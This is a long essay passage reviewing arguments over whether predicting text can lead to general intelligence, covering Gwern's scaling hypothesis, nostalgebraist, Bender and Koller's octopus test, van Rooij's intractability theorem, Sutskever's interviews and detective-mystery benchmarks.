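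A footnote in the essay gives a second estimate of the human level, which supports the opposite conclusion. Gwern looked for tests that both people and models had taken and found very few. On one, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, against an extrapolated 12 for people. On another, GPT-3 had 3.0, or 1.92 with examples, against an unsourced human range of 1 to 2. From this he guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which would put people at 0.86 nats per token. By that estimate, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach the human level. But 0.86 nats per token is 0.29 bits per character, which is less than half of Shannon's lower bound, and no experiment has found a person who predicts anywhere near that well.

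These comparisons do not prove that GPT-3 predicted better than people, because the human figures come from other texts. Gwern's human figure of 0.7 is also near the bottom of Shannon's range and lower than any reader's measured score. A fairer figure would be higher, which would put GPT-3 further ahead. Researchers did not test people directly against models of this kind until 2022.

The claimed gap of more than 0.4 bits between models and people therefore describes the small networks behind Gwern's illustration, and it had disappeared by the time of GPT-3. Like GPT-2's low loss, this is a problem for the human-level version of the claim. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model with a loss below 0.7 "truly" understands everything. GPT-3 seems to have had such a loss, but it couldn't reliably answer whether cheese melts in a fridge. Gwern's question also includes a much stronger condition,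 that the model predict as well as the reader *for every string*. A model that met this condition would answer the cheese question correctly, but a low average loss doesn't imply that a model meets it.

Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures are in different units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits per token, while the 1.73 is in nats. In bits, the loss fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3.3 to 2.5, though the comparison is approximate because the two models were tested on different held-out text. Per character, the drop is about 0.2 bits, which happens to match Collobert and colleagues' gap. The correction supports Gwern's argument, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in loss than he believed.

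### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern calls the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him. It felt "too much like a magic trick" because it started with some information theory and a human benchmark, turned every task into prediction, and concluded that the result would be intelligence. Hutter's AIXI also solves AI in theory, but it needs a computer bigger than the universe, and Gwern saw no reason to expect text prediction to be different.

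He lists several ways it might have failed. The signal from logic and reasoning might be so faint that learning them would take more text than exists. Models might have to be impossibly large. Transformers might be unable to represent abstractions, in which case their loss would level off early. Or a model might keep lowering its loss by learning facts and surface patterns, without ever needing to reason.

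GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. He had expected the scaling curve to bend before 100 billion parameters, and it hadn't. This is good evidence against an early plateau and against the view that transformers were about to reach their limits. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that models keep improving without learning to reason, because loss can fall just as smoothly when a model is only learning more facts, such as football scores. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point more hopefully, writing that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes.

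### A sliver of loss

The most careful reply came from a blogger who accepted most of the argument. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, breaks the case for scaling into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more computing and data, and somebody will pay for it.
2. It might keep falling all the way to the entropy of text.
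3. "Language modeling is AGI-complete": a model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Models get smarter quickly enough, as loss falls, for this to matter.

To support the third step, he points out that anyone who can't write a textbook on étale cohomology (an advanced branch of geometry), or play every part in a debate among leading economists, could still lower their loss. He agrees with the first three steps but rejects the fourth, because most of the abilities people care about might be in the last sliver of loss just above the entropy, too small to measure without a vastly larger test set. Predicting text would then be AI-complete, but this would make no practical difference, because no affordable increase in scale would reach those abilities.

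Gwern's best point therefore also counts against his argument. If the deepest bits are learned last, a power law with an exponent of 0.048 means that each one takes far more compute than the one before. Neither the pretraining thesis nor the scaling law gives the loss at which any particular ability appears. The only evidence for the fourth step is that larger models have become smarter, so the case for it depends on how much smarter GPT-3 was than GPT-2.

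Nostalgebraist thought that people were overestimating GPT-3's few-shot learning. A few-shot test measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer which task the prompt calls for. He cited experiments by another writer, janus, on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often just repeated the French or printed a blank line instead of attempting a translation. The examples seemed to help mostly by making clear that a translation was wanted. He also noted that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task, so either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or being 500 times larger had helped very little.

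His other evidence came from reading a great deal of model output. He ran a bot that had written some 80,000 posts with successively larger models, and he couldn't name one new thing it had learned. The larger models wrote for longer before they said something absurd, but what they said was just as absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, an accurate encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film turns into a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later appears alive in the hospital, and then into a bland film review.

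The objection is right about what follows from the theory, but GPT-3's arithmetic partly answers it. Sums must account for a tiny share of the loss on web text, yet GPT-3 learned to do them. So a model can learn an ability that barely lowers its average loss, though this doesn't establish that it can learn harder abilities too.

Nostalgebraist published the essay unfinished and no longer agreed with all of it. Two corrections made scale look better than it had in the essay. He added that he had overlooked a method, published in March 2021, that got much better performance from GPT models on a standard set of language tasks. He had also written that scaling almost never "flips a switch", but later learned that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden jumps on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

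### Interpolation and rules

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from January 2022, objects that transformers mostly fill in gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² for x between −1 and 1 will fit that stretch well but go wrong at x = 5, because it never learned the rule. The post argues that science needs rules that hold beyond the data, such as Galileo's finding that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not its weight. GPT-3 scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing would score 25%.

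Gwern grants that networks sometimes learn an exact rule, as with simple arithmetic, but expects this to be uncommon. The post describes an experiment with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which squares on a grid are filled at the next step. Researchers built a small network that could represent the rules exactly and trained it on more than a million examples. It failed to learn the rules until it was given many times more parameters than it needed to represent them.

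This argument is about what training finds, so it challenges the practical version of the claim but not the ideal one. A perfect predictor of physics textbooks would need Galileo's rule whether or not any training method could discover it. The Game of Life result is also less damaging than it looks, because extra size did help, roughly as Gwern would have predicted. The physics scores were a fair description of GPT-3, but later models far exceeded them.

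### A case for spending and a warning

Gwern put GPT-3's training cost at around $5 million, which was enormous for academic machine learning but tiny for a government or a large company. He thought training models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. He described OpenAI as a startup betting on the secret that scaling works. Google Brain and DeepMind had the money, staff and hardware to do the same, but in his view they lacked the conviction.

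*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop whose participants also found GPT-3 encouraging. They thought it remarkable that its abilities came just from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3.

The essay uses the same evidence as a warning. No expert Gwern knew of had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do, and half a year later almost none would say in writing what a model 10 or 100 times larger would do. Yet many were sure that general intelligence was far off. He compared them with a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about the atomic bomb, when work on the British bomb had already begun. He argued that the experts' reassurances carried no information, because they would offer them whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

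Gwern was right to complain about confidence without forecasts, but he couldn't make those forecasts either, because the formula predicts only loss. He asks what future models would learn and answers "I don't know". That ignorance is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but a much weaker reason to expect general intelligence at any particular scale.

People concerned about AI safety read the essay mainly as a warning. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* calls Gwern perhaps the best-known promoter of the idea that scaling is something to worry about. But a warning about scaling was hard to separate from an argument for it. The post also observes that OpenAI's papers gave researchers a reason to invest in computing, which many in the AI safety community feared would start a race.

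### How the forecasts turned out

In May 2022 Gwern reviewed his predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he has since added notes on how accurate the review was. His main claim from 2020 had held up well. Loss was still falling with scale, and Google, DeepMind and Facebook were all training very large models, although in 2020 he had thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race. He had also asked in the 2020 essay whether people would soon be discussing giant models trained on text, images and video and combined with reinforcement learning, and in an October 2025 note he answered, "Roughly, yes."

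In the 2020 essay, Gwern expected models to reach trillions of parameters, following OpenAI's finding that extra computing should go mostly into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that models like GPT-3 were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. Gwern then changed his mind and predicted that the parameter counts of ordinary transformers would stop growing for a while. Chinchilla's scaling law also put a floor on the loss, at 1.69 nats per token. Gwern had projected a loss of 1.24 for GPT-4. The two numbers aren't exactly comparable because the text and tokens were different, but a floor anywhere near 1.69 would rule out his projection.

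His biggest mistake in 2022, by his own account, was expecting the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and its popularity panicked them into doing so. He was right that video generation would soon follow image generation. Some other predictions were still unproven in 2025, including one that large vision models would become hard to fool with doctored images.

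In the 2022 review, Gwern also concedes, about the last bits, that a GPT model memorizes a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps only rarely. This is close to the worry he had listed and dismissed in 2020. The concession suggests that a developer who wants reasoning might do better to train for it directly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Gwern had never claimed that prediction alone would produce general intelligence. When asked whether GPT was part of the route to it, he had answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." The least accurate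 forecast so far has been nostalgebraist's. He predicted that larger language models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of scaling. But he was forecasting the effect of scale alone, and the models that proved him wrong also had a good deal of other training.

Efficiency also improved faster than Gwern assumed. In his footnote on human-level prediction, he had the cost of a given level of performance halving every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year, and calculated that a model with 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing would cost about $1 billion in 2038. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better software alone cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. The paper measures capability by benchmark scores instead of loss, so its estimate can't be used to predict when a model would reach a loss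 of 0.86 nats per token, which may well be impossible. But the estimate does mean that developers could reach a given level of ability with far less computing than a fixed curve from 2020 would suggest.

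## Two arguments that learning from text falls short

Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed about how much a larger model would learn from text. Other critics have argued that a model's size is irrelevant. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, hold that text doesn't contain what a model needs to learn meaning. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij holds that even perfect data about human behavior wouldn't be enough, because learning from it would take an impossible amount of computing.

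### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) object to describing models like GPT-2 as "understanding" language. They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. These intentions are about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind, and a listener understands by working out what the speaker wants.

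In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and start chatting. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately. It may notice that some words appear in similar contexts, but it wouldn't recognize a coconut if shown one. Eventually the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and replies to A, pretending to be B.

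At first this works, because most of the conversation is small talk and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't try out the design. It sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B had often said when A talked about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied with the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it.

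Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means. It would fail the test here if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed the deception.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and intentions, which concern things outside language.
2. Text supplies only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.

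Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, and predict that it will eventually use language differently from someone who has learned meaning. More text wouldn't help, they argue, because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

They add evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. This is weak evidence about machines. Television has pictures as well as words, so a lack of visual input can't explain the children's trouble. And GPT-2 learned fluent English grammar from text alone, which no child does.

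As an argument about what training on text can achieve, the octopus story challenges only the practical version of the claim, and it even seems to assume the ideal version. If the octopus could predict exactly what B would say about the bear, its advice would be as good as B's. The story works only because predicting that advice takes some knowledge of bears and sticks.

### How much of the world is in text

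The most obvious reply is that people have seen the world, and what they write depends on what they saw. Someone who had never seen a coconut could read about coconuts falling from palm trees, cracking on rocks and injuring tourists, and conclude that coconuts are hard and heavy and grow high up. Mahoney had made a similar point about blind people and the color of the sky.

This gives a reason to doubt the third premise. People often use effects to infer causes they can't observe, and OpenAI's sentiment neuron had already shown that a network trained on text can do something similar.

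Text alone may still be unable to connect a word to the sight of the thing. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photos, then showing it a picture and asking how many dogs are jumping. They are right that this test would be unfair, since nothing in training connected the words to the pictures. But the bear emergency is different because both A's question and the answer are text. A model could learn from survival guides to suggest tying the sticks into a longer pole, even if it couldn't recognize a stick in a picture.

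The octopus also has unusually poor material to learn from. It has read one long exchange between two people, who may never have mentioned bears, while a language model's training text includes instructions for catapults and accounts of bear attacks. Failing the test wouldn't prove much either. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, describes the test as whether the octopus can keep up the charade indefinitely, which a human impostor might not manage. A person who had never built a catapult might well reply "Cool idea" too.

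Bender and Koller partly concede the point for computer code. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn to run them, since it would never see what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a program should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary for a model that learns to predict all of the text it is trained on. If a file contains the test `assertEquals(8, add(3, 5))`, the model has to work out what `add` does to predict the final 5 from the preceding text, and nobody has to tell it that this is a test. Ordinary writing is full of similar pairs, such as sums with their answers, and Radford and colleagues were counting on these with GPT-2.

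### A failed prediction about arithmetic

To see how a real model would do in the octopus's place, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 for advice about the bear. One output began "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They also entered the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. Four outputs gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

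This was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020, because OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which could add three-digit numbers after being trained only to predict text. Guerzhoy suggests two explanations, which could both be true: that scaling hadn't yet reached its limits, and that a model can learn something like a world model from observation alone.

Later chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is a less clear refutation. Developers train them on human feedback as well as text, and often on images, so they aren't language models in Bender and Koller's sense.

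A defender of the paper's thesis could say that GPT-3 gets sums right without understanding them. The paper makes a similar argument about translation. If a system trained on separate collections of text in two languages ever translated as well as one trained on paired sentences, that "would seem" to contradict the thesis, but the paper suggests concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This saves the thesis, but if any success by a text-trained model shows only that the task didn't need understanding, the argument no longer predicts what such models will be unable to do.

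Guerzhoy finds both arguments in the paper. The first, about learnability, is that models without experience of the world will make mistakes about it. The second, which he calls a category error argument, is that predicting text is the wrong kind of process to count as understanding. The arithmetic result is evidence against the first. No test score could refute the second, but a person who accepts it could still expect text prediction to produce a machine that does everything an intelligent person can do in writing.

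### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a shorter example in an interview in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He said this is obvious to anyone who has lived in the physical world, but he believed no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

Few people would bother to write the rule down, but many sentences depend on it. A novelist might write that a nurse wheeled a trolley to the bed and handed the patient a glass of water from the trolley. To predict the end of that sentence well, a model has to account for the glass moving with the trolley. Chatbots have since answered LeCun's question correctly, but that alone isn't strong evidence that they learned the rule, because people discussed the example widely online and later models may have been trained on the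 answer. Correct answers about trays, trains and shopping carts are better evidence.

LeCun argued more broadly that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy reads this as another claim about learnability. A large enough network can in principle represent a world model, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce one.

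### "Just a next-token predictor"

In 2026 the dispute shifted to what goes on inside the models. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *The Argument*, an online magazine, that modern AI systems are more than next-token predictors because developers also train them in other ways, such as with human feedback. Some readers replied that this extra training only adds to a system that still basically predicts tokens.

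In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that both sides have given next-token prediction too much importance. He distinguishes how a system is trained from what it computes. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander also draws on the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory inputs. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still does addition. Training on next-token prediction might similarly produce a model that does addition, because that is a good way to predict the answer.

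His example of what a model computes comes from Anthropic's study of how its Claude models predict where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It could use a separate internal signal for each position, but lines of 100 characters would need 100 signals. It could use one signal that grows with the count, but it can't read a single signal precisely enough. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as a compromise in which Claude represents the count as a position along a spiraling curve in six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating such curves.

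In March 2025, Anthropic researchers had also found evidence that a model producing one token at a time can plan several words ahead. They gave a Claude model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and traced the internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) that led to its output. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

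These results are good evidence for Alexander's distinction, because they show that a system trained to predict the next token can count, compare and plan instead of looking up which token usually follows the last one. The results are much weaker evidence that the model has learned about the world. Line lengths and rhymes are properties of text, so Bender and Koller could accept both results and say that Claude has learned more about form. Claude was also trained further after it learned to predict text, so it is hard to say how much of the planning came from prediction.

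Alexander writes that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model", which goes beyond what the line-break study showed. His comparison with the brain also does not address the difference that matters most to the octopus argument, which is that the brain predicts sights, sounds and the results of its own actions, while a language model predicts words that people wrote. Alexander acknowledges that critics raise the difference between tokens and sense data, but leaves it for another essay.

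*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of research on people and AI systems, takes a position similar to his. It challenges the division between human understanding and "mere" pattern matching, since both seem to rely on statistical processing and approximation.

Olivia Guest, one of van Rooij's coauthors, draws the opposite lesson from prediction in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a June 2026 press release from Radboud University. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them, but the tables don't explain the tides. Guest is criticizing psychologists who treat a model that predicts human behavior as a theory of it, and the comparison works well against them. It is weaker as an argument about whether the model itself is intelligent, because a tide table covers one regular phenomenon, while a model of text has to handle whatever people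 write about. People can also do sums and tell jokes without being able to explain how they do it.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the second argument, that nobody could use learning from data to find a program that behaves as people do. They grant that such a program could exist, because they accept that human thinking is a form of computation. Their argument doesn't depend on what is missing from text.

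Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer, has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, with no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves in a roughly human way.

"Roughly" sets a very low bar. Let s be a situation, described in n bits, let B be the set of possible behaviors, and let B_s be the ones a person might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia's program A has to satisfy

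$$\Pr[A(s)\in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 behaviors out of 1,000 would be human-like, it is 1%, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. A margin of 1/n², for example, is one in a million when n is 1,000. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its chance of success must also be above a limit of this kind.

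Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Like most results of this type, it depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each pairing an n-bit input with a single output bit, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts the output perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard.

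Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the output bits as human behavior.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

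This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call systems that look human-like "decoys" and say these will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a feasible way to make and combine the pieces would be a feasible way to make the whole. Van Rooij repeated the central claim in the 2026 press release, saying that companies "won't even be able to get close" however much they spend on training.

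### The gap between the theorem and people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified the proof's main problem. The first step of the reduction gives the learning method an arbitrary set of examples and treats it as human behavior. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, but it gives no reason to think that people are one of the hard sources. The same reasoning would prove that a computer can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have labeled well since 2012.

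Intractability results usually concern the worst case. Making a school timetable is also NP-hard in general, yet schools manage it because the timetables they need are rarely the hardest possible. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behavior is among the hard cases. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* points out two obstacles. The proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the learning system's built-in tendencies, which can make some kinds of pattern easier to learn than others. Restricting the proof to a subset of the data wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would then have to define the subset.

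The examples in Hirahara's proof are nothing like human behavior. When a perfect program exists, it counts the 1s at certain positions in the input and reports whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy with the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a *small* program could do the same.

Any rule of this kind takes only about n bits to write down, one for each position in the input. The size limit can therefore make learning hard only when it is below about n bits, which would make the program shorter than the description of a single situation. Nobody builds AI under a limit like that. GPT-3's parameters take up far more space than any text it can read at once. Other learning problems seem to be hard even without a size limit, if one assumes that certain codes are unbreakable. A version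 of the theorem based on those problems might survive this objection, but it would still have to connect them to people.

The low bar makes the theorem look even less applicable. If human writing were like the hard cases, no feasible method could predict it noticeably better than chance. Yet GPT-3 could usually supply the last word of a passage, which random guessing would almost never do. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard, which is hard to reconcile with this result. They could reply that writing is only a small part of human behavior, or that the difficulty appears when situations become long and complex enough, though the theorem doesn't establish how long that is.

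The 2026 classification puts van Rooij and colleagues' argument under learnability, along with LeCun's and part of Bender and Koller's. The other types are arguments that human-level language is uncomputable, would take too long to compute, can't be represented by language models, or isn't a computational process at all. Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the flaw.

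He also raises a more general difficulty for arguments of this type. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process could produce human-level language. It is a weaker reply to the narrower claim that nobody can produce it by learning from examples of human behavior, because evolution had no such examples to learn from.

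### Hard to learn, but still AI-complete

Even a repaired theorem would count only against the practical version of the claim, not the ideal one, because Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-like behavior exists and argue only that learning can't find it.

A skeptic could consistently hold that predicting text perfectly would require general intelligence and that this is why no machine will learn to do it. If Mahoney is right, a perfect predictor of human text could answer any written question as a person would, so a fast way to learn perfect prediction would also be a fast way to learn human-like behavior in writing. A proof that learning such behavior is intractable would therefore show that learning perfect prediction is intractable too.

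## Sutskever's case for next-token prediction, 2022–2025

While these critics argued that learning from text or behavior must fall short, Ilya Sutskever was telling interviewers nearly the opposite. He had coauthored the 2011 paper that cited Hutter and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3 and GPT-4. He made his case across several interviews, mostly through examples, so one has to piece it together.

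### From tokens to the people who wrote them

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg asked Sutskever how prediction is connected to understanding (*What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, Greenberg 2022). Sutskever gave what he called "an intuitive argument" that guessing extremely well what comes next in a text requires a real degree of understanding. He added that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, while anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word and then work on improving it.

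This is a good reason for engineers to care about prediction, but it makes the argument hard to check. Without some other measure of understanding, the claim that better prediction means more understanding can't be shown to be false. Greenberg had also pointed out that people often expect a task to require general intelligence and then find that a narrow program can do it. Sutskever agreed and gave chess as an example. The idea that predicting text well requires understanding it is the same kind of intuition.

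He gave a fuller version in 2023. One occasion was a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, recorded the day after GPT-4's release according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). Another was an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network that learns to predict text learns to compress it.
2. To compress text really well, the network has to find whatever produced the patterns in it.
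3. People produced them, and people have thoughts, feelings and ideas about the world they live in.
4. The network therefore learns a compressed model of people and their world, which becomes more detailed as its predictions improve.

The link between prediction and compression is mathematically exact, but Sutskever's claim about what good compression requires is doubtful. In Alan Thompson's edited transcript of the Huang talk, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that good compression "must extract all the hidden secrets" in the data. That is plausible for the best possible compression, if "secrets" means patterns that affect the text. A network that compresses less well can fail to learn the patterns that would save the fewest bits.

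Sutskever also called text "a projection of the world", like a shadow. A ball and a can may cast the same round shadow, so one shadow isn't enough to identify the object, but shadows from many angles narrow the possibilities much further. Millions of writers describing the same world supply many angles, but their text can't reveal a feature that never affected what anyone wrote.

Sutskever used color to show how visual information slowly leaks into text. A network that has never received an image can learn from text that red is closer to orange than to blue. People hear only about a billion words in a lifetime, so they need eyes to learn such things quickly, but a network can read trillions. He therefore doubted that anything is strictly impossible to learn from text, and described the choice between text and images as "more of an exchange rate". This answers the octopus story better than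 a flat denial would, because it accepts that text is a slow way to learn about physical objects such as coconuts.

### Naming the culprit

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the murderer is ___. Sutskever argued that predicting the name well requires a deep understanding of the book.

Suppose that in a detective novel, one of six suspects at a house party poisons the host's cocoa. In chapter 3, the cook leaves the cup on the hall table at nine. In chapter 5, a guest complains that the piano has been locked all week and nobody can find the key. In chapter 7, the nephew tells the detective that he was playing the piano from nine until half past. In chapter 9, a chemist explains that only a lot of sugar would hide the taste of the poison. An attentive reader may remember the nephew joking at breakfast about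 his uncle's four spoonfuls.

To get from the clues to the nephew, a predictor has to track where everyone was at nine, detect that two remarks made chapters apart can't both be true, determine which speaker had a reason to lie, and work out who knew about the sugar. It also has to account for the author misleading readers, since a nephew who looks this guilty by chapter 9 may be a decoy. The correct next name may not even be the killer's. If the detective first accuses an innocent guest to trap the real killer, the correct prediction is the guest's name.

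But there are other ways to do well on that word. Murderers in such books usually appear early and are rarely the first person the police arrest. For a well-known book, reviews and plot summaries give the answer outright. With invented probabilities, the options compare like this:

| How the model arrives at the name | Probability given to the name | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly among six suspects | 1/6 | 2.58 |
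| Uses genre habits to rule out three | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Works through the clues | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Remembers a plot summary | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In Sutskever's detective novel example, a model predicting the culprit's name in a famous book gets the lowest loss by remembering a summary, which works slightly better than solving the crime. An observer can therefore learn very little from a correct name about how the model got it. In a book that nobody has discussed, genre habits narrow the suspects to three, and only the clues can lower the loss much further. The example is convincing because of this last reduction, about 1.4 bits. But the reduction comes on one word in a whole novel, and the example doesn't show that training will teach a model to achieve it.

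Greenberg had asked about recall too, having seen GPT-3 reproduce exact sentences from famous books. Sutskever replied that memorizing and generalizing are compatible. He described taking every function that fits the training data perfectly, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand, and averaging their predictions. Every function has memorized the data, yet the average can predict new cases very well. He is right that memorization doesn't rule out understanding, but a correct answer about an old book is no evidence of understanding either.

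The Huang talk inspired an experiment that ran into this problem. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested whether three OpenAI models could name the culprits in out-of-copyright mysteries. GPT-4-turbo got 83.5% right and GPT-4o 82.7%. But Gupta acknowledges that the models had probably trained on the stories and notes about them, and most of the answer key came from published study notes. Gupta also changed the characters' names to disrupt recall. Swapping all the names lowered accuracy, but the paper is inconsistent about the effect of using famous names. According to the abstract they lowered accuracy, while according to the results section they raised it.

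Little-known puzzles are a better test. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) used 191 short mysteries from a puzzle website, each with a multiple-choice question. GPT-3 solved 28%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4, whose progress Sutskever was using the detective story to explain, solved 38%. That improvement is in the direction his argument predicts, but GPT-4 still scored below the website's human solvers, who averaged 47%. The best solvers exceeded 80%.

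Real novels are also a less clear-cut test than the example suggests. *DetectiveQA* (2024), another set of test questions, uses only "orthodox" detective fiction, which gives readers the same evidence as the detective. It excludes other detective novels because many put storytelling ahead of rigorous reasoning. If a book withholds the decisive clue, even a perfect predictor may be left with several suspects. Sutskever allowed for this in 2022, when he said that a very good system might narrow the name down to two or three.

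### A wiser person who does not exist

Mahoney's ideal machine would get long multiplications wrong as often as people do, which suggests that a predictor of human text can't outperform the people who wrote the text. Patel raised this objection with Sutskever in 2023. Sutskever replied that one could ask a sufficiently smart network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, he said, but the network might be able to extrapolate how they would behave.

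Patel asked where the network would get that insight. "From the data of regular people," Sutskever answered. He said a network that had learned how people's characteristics lead to what they write could predict what someone with a new set of characteristics would write. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Part of this is easy to accept. Few people know both tropical medicine and maritime law, but a model that predicts doctors and lawyers well could draw on both to advise a ship's captain. A model can also cancel out scattered mistakes. If 60% of people get a multiplication right and the rest make different errors, a machine that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. Mahoney's machine, which picks answers in proportion to their probability, will be right 60% of the time. Choosing the most probable answer fails when most people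 make the same mistake.

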